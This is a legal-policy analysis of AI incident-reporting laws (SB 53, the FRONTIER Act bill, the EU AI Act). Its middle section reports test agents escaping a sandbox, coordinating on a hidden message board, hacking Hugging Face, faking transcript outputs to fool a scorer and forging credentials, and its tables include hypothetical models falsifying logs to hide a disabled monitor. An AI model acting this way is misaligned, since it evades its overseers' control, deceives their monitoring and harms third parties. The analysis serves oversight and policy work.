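The same borrowing makes it unclear how much harm has to occur. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and the attacker releases it in a crowded station but kills only three people. Under a narrow reading, a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, so the attack isn't reportable. Under a broader reading, the attack is reportable because the dangerous event has happened and caused harm, and the act sets no minimum for that harm. The broader reading would serve the act's purposes better, but the narrow one fits the definition more closely, and a court could adopt either.

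Three exclusions narrow the term further. The first covers information provided by a model if a substantially similar form is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot invoke the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. But a model that explains material as a patient tutor would can be more useful than a textbook with the same contents, and the exclusion does not clearly distinguish between the two.

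The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces used a frontier model to select targets and the model contributed to 60 deaths, the developer would need to know whether the operation was lawful to decide whether it had to report. In practice, the developer would probably get that answer from the executive branch's own lawyers.

The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion adds little, but it gives developers a clause to cite when an AI agent causes damage through somebody else's program.

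### The clocks, and what happens to a report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, counted from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer that knows what happened but has not yet classified it can argue that it has discovered an event, not an incident. The SEC's rule on cyber incidents has a similar weakness, but its deadline runs from the company's own determination. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, which makes the argument harder to make.

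If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This duty applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The theft of model weights does not qualify under the first description until somebody has been hurt. A developer that learns a thief plans to use its model in an attack tomorrow would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, though it would presumably call the police anyway. Only deception by a model can trigger the 24-hour duty before any harm has occurred.

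The Office's reporting mechanism must cover four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer can amend its report later. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office must review only the developers' reports.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Filing a report does not halt the model's use or start any other deadline. In that respect, a developer has less reason to avoid reporting than a president facing the 60-day limit on hostilities, although it may still fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

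Another exclusion appears near the end of SB 53, outside the definitions. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government entity. If a defence contract forbade a developer to disclose failures of a model it had supplied, the developer could argue that the contract removed its duty to report them to California, and the state might never see the relevant clause.

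From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that readers may still be able to work out which ones were involved. The Office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If the first report includes very few incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether little went wrong or the definition excluded much of what did.

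The state's Department of Technology must begin annual reviews on the same date and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report. The legislature did not ask it to review the definitions of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", which determine what developers must report.

Even when an event falls outside the definition, SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it faces a penalty if it does not follow the framework. If its framework promised to report stolen weights whether or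 not anyone was hurt, the attorney general could enforce that promise, but the developer could avoid this obligation by leaving the promise out.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps California's four kinds of incident and most of California's wording. It covers unauthorised access to, modification of, or copying of weights, as well as "loss of control of such model", but mentions neither death nor injury in describing these incidents. Its descriptions of materialised catastrophic risk and of deception are nearly the same as California's.

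The bill also makes small changes to the definition of "catastrophic risk". It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model might help with, and it replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is not publicly available. Under the second change, elementary help would count if it was unavailable elsewhere, while expert help might not count if an attacker could have found it in a library. The thresholds are still more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, from a single incident.

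Six invented events show where the two definitions diverge.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model that runs warehouse robots stops responding to its developer, and a robot breaks a worker's arm | Reportable as a loss of control | Reportable as a loss of control |
| A model gets out of its sandbox and runs programs on the developer's other servers for two hours, until staff shut it down | Not reportable, unless it also deceived the developer in a way that demonstrates a greater catastrophic risk | Depends on what "loss of control" means |
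| During routine coding work, a model falsifies a log to hide that it has switched off a monitor | Reportable only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | The same, unless it also counts as a loss of control |
| On a user's instructions, a model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that does $900 million in damage | Probably not reportable, because the damage is below $1 billion | Probably not reportable, for the same reason |
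| A user kills 60 people with a chemical weapon made with a model's expert and unpublished instructions | Reportable | Reportable |

The bill closes a clear gap by requiring developers to report stolen weights, with no minimum severity. Under its wording, an employee who opened a weights file without permission and then closed it would have caused a reportable incident. To avoid reporting, a developer could dispute whether the access was unauthorised. Permission granted after a theft did not help Uber's former security chief, but a company could write broad internal permissions in advance.

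The new deadline leaves less room for delay. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The sponsors' discussion draft, published seven weeks earlier, had allowed 15 days. If engineers see on Monday that an outsider has downloaded a model's weights, the 72 hours start on Monday, even if the company's lawyers need two weeks to classify the incident. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. A company could argue that it learned nothing until the engineers told a manager, although that would be hard to defend for long.

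The 24-hour duty still starts when the developer "discovers" an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Because the theft of model weights would count as an incident even if no one had been injured, this duty could now apply before an attack. The 72-hour duty to tell the Commerce Department applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour clause, which mentions only a law enforcement agency. Under a literal reading, developers might have to report the most urgent incidents only to law enforcement. The drafters more likely wanted both reports, and a few extra words would make that clear.

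The bill would also fix the mismatch between California's duty and its penalty. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. A report filed 30 days late could therefore cost $30 million, whereas under SB 53 a single late report would probably count as one violation, with a maximum of $1 million. After *Bittner*, the bill sensibly specifies how to count violations. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over breaches, alongside the federal attorney general.

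Developers would submit incident reports confidentially to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, and only staff with a specific need to know could see them. The bill expressly exempts outside assessors' reports from the federal freedom of information law but does not do the same for incident reports. The practical difference may be small, because an agency can often withhold trade secrets under that law's general exemptions. The under secretary would send Congress and the president an anonymised summary each year, starting by 1 January 2028.

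A federal report could have heavier consequences than a Californian one. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals possible. After a critical safety incident, the under secretary could also require the largest developers to undergo an extra outside assessment.

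None of this follows automatically from a report, an important difference from the War Powers Resolution. But a developer would know that a candid report might give the secretary the facts needed for an order. It therefore has a reason to prefer a narrow meaning of the trigger term, and the bill offers one obvious candidate.

### Loss of control, undefined

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control". The omission matters less in SB 53, because its injury condition already excludes most cases. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition, which makes its text broader, but a narrow interpretation of "loss of control" could still limit what developers must report.

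When the model ran programs on its developer's other servers for two hours, the developer lost control in the broader sense, because the model went beyond the limits set for it. In the narrower sense, a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop the model, and the staff stopped this one as soon as they noticed. Under the narrower definition, almost any incident that ends with someone switching the model off goes unreported, however much damage came first.

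The bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control" by its developer or user. A developer could argue that Congress used a different phrase for incidents because it meant something more serious, a complete loss of control. The government could answer that when a model evades control, its developer has lost control of it.

The bill's reporting duty probably covers accidents during internal testing of unreleased models. A developer could argue that it covers only deployed models, citing the section that limits state laws, which mentions "loss of control over a deployed model". But the incident definition uses the phrase "such model", meaning any frontier model, and when Congress includes a limit in one clause and omits it in another, courts usually assume that it did so on purpose. The reporting form must also state whether an incident involved internal use, which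 would make no sense if such incidents were exempt.

The under secretary may not be able to settle the matter by regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the under secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow. The bill allows rules on the format and content of reports, among other things, but does not expressly authorise the under secretary to define "critical safety incident". Under *Loper Bright*, a developer that disagreed with the under secretary's reading of "loss of control" could therefore ask a court to decide its meaning afresh. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require that it be construed liberally.

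### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at three "closely related" state laws: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state could argue that an obligation it enacted before the federal law is not "new". But the word "enforce" and the sponsors' account of the clause's purpose both suggest that it covers existing laws too.

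There is a fair case for a single national rule. The bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Cybersecurity incidents already fall under dozens of federal reporting requirements, and a developer handling an emergency should not also have to compare definitions from several states. The federal rule would also protect the public more than SB 53 does when weights are stolen.

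The bill would bar states from requiring some incident reports that it would not itself require. Its description of incident reporting includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation", as well as other events that bear on a model's potential to contribute to catastrophic harm. That would cover many near misses. Federal law would require a developer to report a failed safeguard only if the event also met the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, a state could not require a developer to report that a model's safeguards against weapons questions had failed for a week.

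The bill sets no later effective date for its limit on state laws, so on its face the limit would apply from the day of enactment. But the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the mechanism for filing the required federal reports. For up to six months, a developer might owe no enforceable report to a state and have no way to file a federal one.

States would keep their generally applicable laws, which probably include the data-breach rules that Uber broke in 2016. They could still protect minors, set conditions for their own purchases of AI, and regulate companies that only use AI systems. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

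Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates the California act. This would spare developers duplicate reports while still letting the state enforce the duty. The FRONTIER Act, as written, does not allow this arrangement.

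### The federal bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is not close to becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its cosponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and lists no action since its referral that day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it to revive it.

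The text may change before then. The June discussion draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the limit in the introduced bill has no end date. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the bill to include rules on containing models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, linked this to the July incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. Such rules could settle part of the dispute over "loss of control", for instance by stating that a model outside its sandbox is outside its developer's control.

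Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, deals directly with incidents. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June. It would cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). Developers would have seven days from discovery to report to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

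Moran's bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who would define the duty. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and set the reporting thresholds, in consultation with AI developers and other experts. A department can correct a bad threshold faster than Congress can, but it can also raise one, as the White House budget office did for breaches of personal data. Because the companies required to report would help design the thresholds, the duty could be narrowed before any incident took place.

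| Law or bill | Trigger | Harm required | Clock | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary duty | Critical safety incident | Death or bodily injury for weights and loss of control; harm from a materialised catastrophic risk; none for deception | 15 days from discovery | The developer |
| SB 53, urgent duty | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same, plus the imminent risk | 24 hours from discovery | The developer |
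| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duty (bill) | Critical safety incident | Harm from a materialised catastrophic risk; none for weights, loss of control or deception | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | The developer, though the clock runs from the facts and not from its conclusion |
| FRONTIER Act, urgent duty (bill) | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same, plus the imminent risk | 24 hours from discovery | The developer |
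| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Depends on thresholds that Commerce would set | Seven days from discovery | Commerce sets the thresholds, and the developer applies them |

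## Why did the July 2026 intrusions by AI agents not have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. They were right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, which require an injury or a very large loss. It is less clear than the officials suggested that the agents' conduct fell outside the fourth kind, deception of the developer. The best public evidence on this appeared only after the officials had answered.

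### What happened, and who noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. It ran as many agents, each working on its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

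The agents got around both restrictions. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. They wanted to trick the test's automated scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

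Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal software service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and the internet access |
| 5 July | The agents' activity has caused an outage, so OpenAI opens a security incident and starts blocking their access |
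| 8 July | The agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has breached its systems |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents, and they connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
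| 30 July | Anthropic announces that its Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, the first in April |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Mehraj and Jayaprakash (2026) report for Reuters that the agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs.

Anthropic's incidents began with a human error that connected a test environment to the internet. In one of them, a model mistook a real company's database for a fictional target. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old tests after OpenAI's announcement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Two of the three victims had not noticed anything. SB 53's reporting period starts at discovery, so it could not have begun before Anthropic's review, about three months after the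 first intrusion.

Meta disclosed a similar incident within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. Pho (2026) notes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that nobody had disclosed it before.

### No injury, no report

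Within days of OpenAI's announcement, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined SB 53's four categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that three did not apply because each requires actual harm of a kind that had not occurred.

Even if OpenAI conceded that it had lost control of its models for more than a week, it would owe no report under the loss-of-control category, because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. The category on access to model weights also requires death or bodily injury, so it doesn't apply either, whatever the agents reached inside OpenAI's network.

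The attack did not fall under SB 53's category on catastrophic risk because the harm was too small. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. The models did show two of the behaviours on the law's list, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

Even if a court construed the act liberally, it would probably reject the argument that the intrusions, like the nerve agent that kills only three people, were a catastrophic risk that materialised without causing the full catastrophe. The agents did gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and a malicious intruder might have done enormous damage from there. But while a nerve agent in a crowded station is plainly capable of killing more than 50 people, it's much harder to show that agents looking for clues about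 a test scorer posed a material risk of a billion-dollar loss.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

An incident can fall under the deception category without causing injury, but it must meet all of the category's conditions. The first is deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues partly answered this on 26 August. They found that the agents had put great effort into falsifying the records of their own actions. The agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained outputs that an agent had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method.

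The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". As an example of the most severe cases, he cites a misleading description that an agent attached to a malicious code change. The full report shows that the change targeted Hugging Face, and lying to another company does not count under SB 53.

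A developer could therefore argue that its models tried to fool scoring software, which measures skill and is not a control or a form of monitoring. But the scoring software belonged to OpenAI, and the transcripts were OpenAI's record of what its agents did. An employee who falsifies invoices to get them past the accounting software is still deceiving the employer. The act's test is whether the model used deceptive techniques against the developer, and it doesn't require that the model meant to deceive a person.

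A second event may be a better example of deception. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services on 13 July. A forged credential misrepresents who is asking for access, and an access system is plainly a control. But much hacking involves false credentials, so this reading would count many ordinary break-ins as deception. That may be acceptable when the developer's own model is breaking in.

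The investigators' evidence was limited. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they worried that it described deceptive behaviour too charitably. Almost all their data stopped at 13 July. Over the next six days, when deception of OpenAI would have mattered most, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded those events.

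### Which evaluations SB 53 excludes

Many accounts of the case said more simply that OpenAI owed no report because it was running a safety evaluation. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Pho also describes the duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

SB 53 has no such general exclusion. It excludes evaluations only in the deception category, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. If a model had caused an injury during the same test, the exclusion would not have covered that injury.

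OpenAI designed ExploitGym runs to measure hacking. The instructions told each agent to use one particular vulnerability and said that it would fail if it used another route, so the test was meant to discourage cheating. Arnold and Llerena also think this condition is arguably met. OpenAI could answer that a test of hacking encourages trickery, and that impossible tasks with no easy way to give up made cheating likely. But the impossible tasks were an unintended flaw in the benchmark, not part of its design. The agents' activity in May and June took place during training, which makes the exclusion even harder to apply.

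### Did it show a greater risk of catastrophe?

Arnold and Llerena think the catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet. They accept that autonomous hacking increases what a model could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and they think this incident was far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

OpenAI would have some trouble arguing in court that the incident revealed no material increase in risk, given its own statements and actions. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". In August it described it as a "warning shot" for the world, which showed that capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It also quarantined the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs.

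A developer would still have a good textual argument for not reporting. SB 53 covers deception only if the model uses it "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. The break-in at Hugging Face was alarming, but the faked transcript entries were trivial, so a developer could argue that only the hacking demonstrated that risk. The forged credentials are harder to separate from the hacking, because they were part of how agents took over OpenAI's systems.

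On the published evidence, a developer could defend a decision not to report, and a regulator could have defended the opposite view. Three investigators needed about 1,300 transcripts and roughly $400,000 worth of AI use to learn even this much about the agents' motives. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, a report would have been due on 3 August, more than three weeks before the investigators' findings came out. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole arrangement because incident reports are supposed to produce such information, but under SB 53 the developer needs it before deciding whether to report.

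### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

The spokesperson's statement is true, but it doesn't settle whether the act covers this incident. It is also unclear whether the Office considered the deception category. The Assembly committee's background paper for the hearing said that developers must report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but it left out deception. Anyone who relied on that description would have readily concluded that this incident did not have to be reported.

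The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was less comfortable and told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A state that relies on developers to report cannot easily check whether they are complying.

The intrusions did not have to be reported mostly because the definitions are narrow as written. A break-in at a software company clearly did not involve "bodily injury", and the $1 billion threshold leaves almost as little room for argument. Excluding the intrusions from the deception category did require a narrow reading, under which fooling a scorer or forging a credential is not deception of the developer, or does not demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk. Unusually, the office that would have received the report publicly defended this outcome. In the disputes over "hostilities" and over Uber's self-driving cars, the party responsible for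 reporting had argued for the narrow meaning.

Other officials have sought the facts through investigations. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 21 August, after joining other states in a letter to the company, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation. In 2025 he approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring under an agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, says that he is watching the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy, among others. An attorney general can get far more information from a subpoena than from SB 53's short incident report, but has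 to know that something happened before sending one.

### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after the governor signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Next Web, it proposed defining these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data.

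Those words closely fit the Hugging Face attack and don't require an injury, deception or a billion-dollar loss. The word "could" might even cover a failed attempt. But an agent that took over only OpenAI's own servers would fall outside the definition, because OpenAI is not a third party to itself. The company addressed such cases separately by asking for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A duty to monitor also doesn't require a company to tell the state what it finds, so the legislature would have had to connect the new definition to the reporting rules.

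*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company and thinks the proposal could burden smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition. He adds that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned California's governor that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

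The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment seems to have passed. In an article of 9 September, Pho mentions OpenAI's call for a stronger law and still describes SB 53 with its original limits.

### The same facts under other wording

Before California adopted SB 53, it considered a broader term for the events that must be reported. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of an "artificial intelligence safety incident". New York's legislature passed similar wording in the first version of its RAISE Act in 2025, but the current law uses SB 53's definition, as does Illinois's law.

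| Law or bill | Words that decide the case | OpenAI's intrusion | Anthropic's intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the current New York and Illinois laws | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer | Arguably not reportable | Not reportable, unless evidence of deception emerges |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unrequested autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of controls that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Probably reportable | Arguable |
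| RAISE Act, as first passed | Much the same events, if they provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Probably reportable | Arguable |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Loss of control | Probably reportable | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident, unless the research exemption applies | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He is probably right, because the agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and the controls that should have kept them off the internet failed completely. SB 1047 would not have required either event to involve deception or an injury.

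A developer could still have disputed whether the incident met SB 1047's definition, which required it to increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI might have argued that the escape only revealed what its models could already do. That argument would be weaker under New York's first version, which covered incidents that provided evidence of an increased risk. OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" is close to an admission that this one did.

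Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, the case would depend on the undefined term "loss of control". OpenAI could argue that it kept control because it stopped the test runs once it knew what the agents were doing. That argument is weaker than it would be for a developer whose staff shut down an escaped model within hours, because OpenAI did not know for eleven days after the agents regained internet access, and a developer can hardly control agents whose activities it has not noticed. Anthropic could argue more plausibly that it never lost control, since its own error connected the models to the internet and they went on doing the kind of task it had given them.

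The bill's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI announced its involvement two days after the alert. It might have mattered much more in May, when an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know what this meant. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, and if those events were already a loss of control, OpenAI would have owed a federal report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's current text leaves both conditions open to dispute.

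### The research exemption in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report a serious incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
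- serious harm to property or the environment;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The EU rules have no billion-dollar threshold. OpenAI has said its agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. If that data included Europeans' personal data, the Commission could argue that the incident involved a breach of data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. If the agents took only test materials and passwords, the Commission would have to show serious harm to property.

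The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not need to argue about any of this. Lawyers think the exemption means the law doesn't cover the companies' testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption fits OpenAI's research model well, since the company never meant to sell it.

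The exemption is hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on the European market in early July. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5% of the activity to it, and OpenAI says its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. Under the act, the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could say the conditions became real-world when the agents reached a working company's servers, though that clause seems to have been written for planned trials, not escapes.

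Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models, asking, among other things, whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. She did not name the companies.

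On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Risk assessment is a separate duty from incident reporting. A fine for that failure would test the research exemption but could leave undecided whether either company had to report the incidents to the AI Office.

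## How can duties to report AI capabilities be narrowed?

A capability report informs an authority of what a model can do, ideally before anything has gone wrong, whereas an incident report is made after something has. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a capability report could include the results of safety evaluations, evidence that a model can deceive people or help with cyberattacks, and descriptions of future training runs.

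Unlike a chemical leak, a model's ability to design a weapon can't be dated to a particular day, so legislators need some other event to trigger the duty to report. They have used training that uses a certain amount of computing power, the release of a model, its use inside the company, and the developer's own judgement that it has become dangerous. The developer has some control over all of these, because it decides how long to train, what to release and which tests to run.

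### Computing power

SB 53 treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train it. The EU's AI Act sets a similar threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts.

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each of which completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they complete about 6.9 × 10^23 a day, so the model crosses the threshold in California's SB 53 during day 145. If the company stops after day 144, at about 9.95 × 10^25 operations, it has practically the same model, but SB 53 does not apply to it because the law's text is narrow, as in the case of the 95-kilogram leak.

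The company would have trouble staying under the threshold, though, because developers rarely stop after the initial training run. They usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) adds the computation for both to the total, so one more day of training on the same chips would make this a frontier model.

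Other arrangements are harder to place:

- **A model trained on another model's answers.** Developers call this distillation, and it can give a small model much of a large one's ability. The act counts the original training run and any modifications to "a preceding foundation model". A distilled model is arguably a new model, so the computation that went into the large one would not count.
- **A model with two developers.** One company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and a second company adds 2 × 10^24. The result is over the line. But a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to cross it, and on the natural reading neither company has.
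- **Several models sold as one.** A company trains three specialist models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and puts them behind a single chat window. The total is 1.8 × 10^26, but no single model reaches the line.

The act also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, although a model that works on a question for an hour can often do more than one that answers immediately.

The threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less computation. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need another law. In its annual reviews, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training begins if a definition will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

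The FRONTIER Act would make this problem harder to fix. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the under secretary of commerce may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the under secretary to consider advances in efficiency, but those are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

### The federal order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold, requiring developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on genetic sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

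Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain, so a developer above the reporting threshold could have submitted one with very little information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report under it.

### Release

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may put all of this information in a system card, the safety document many developers already publish with a new model.

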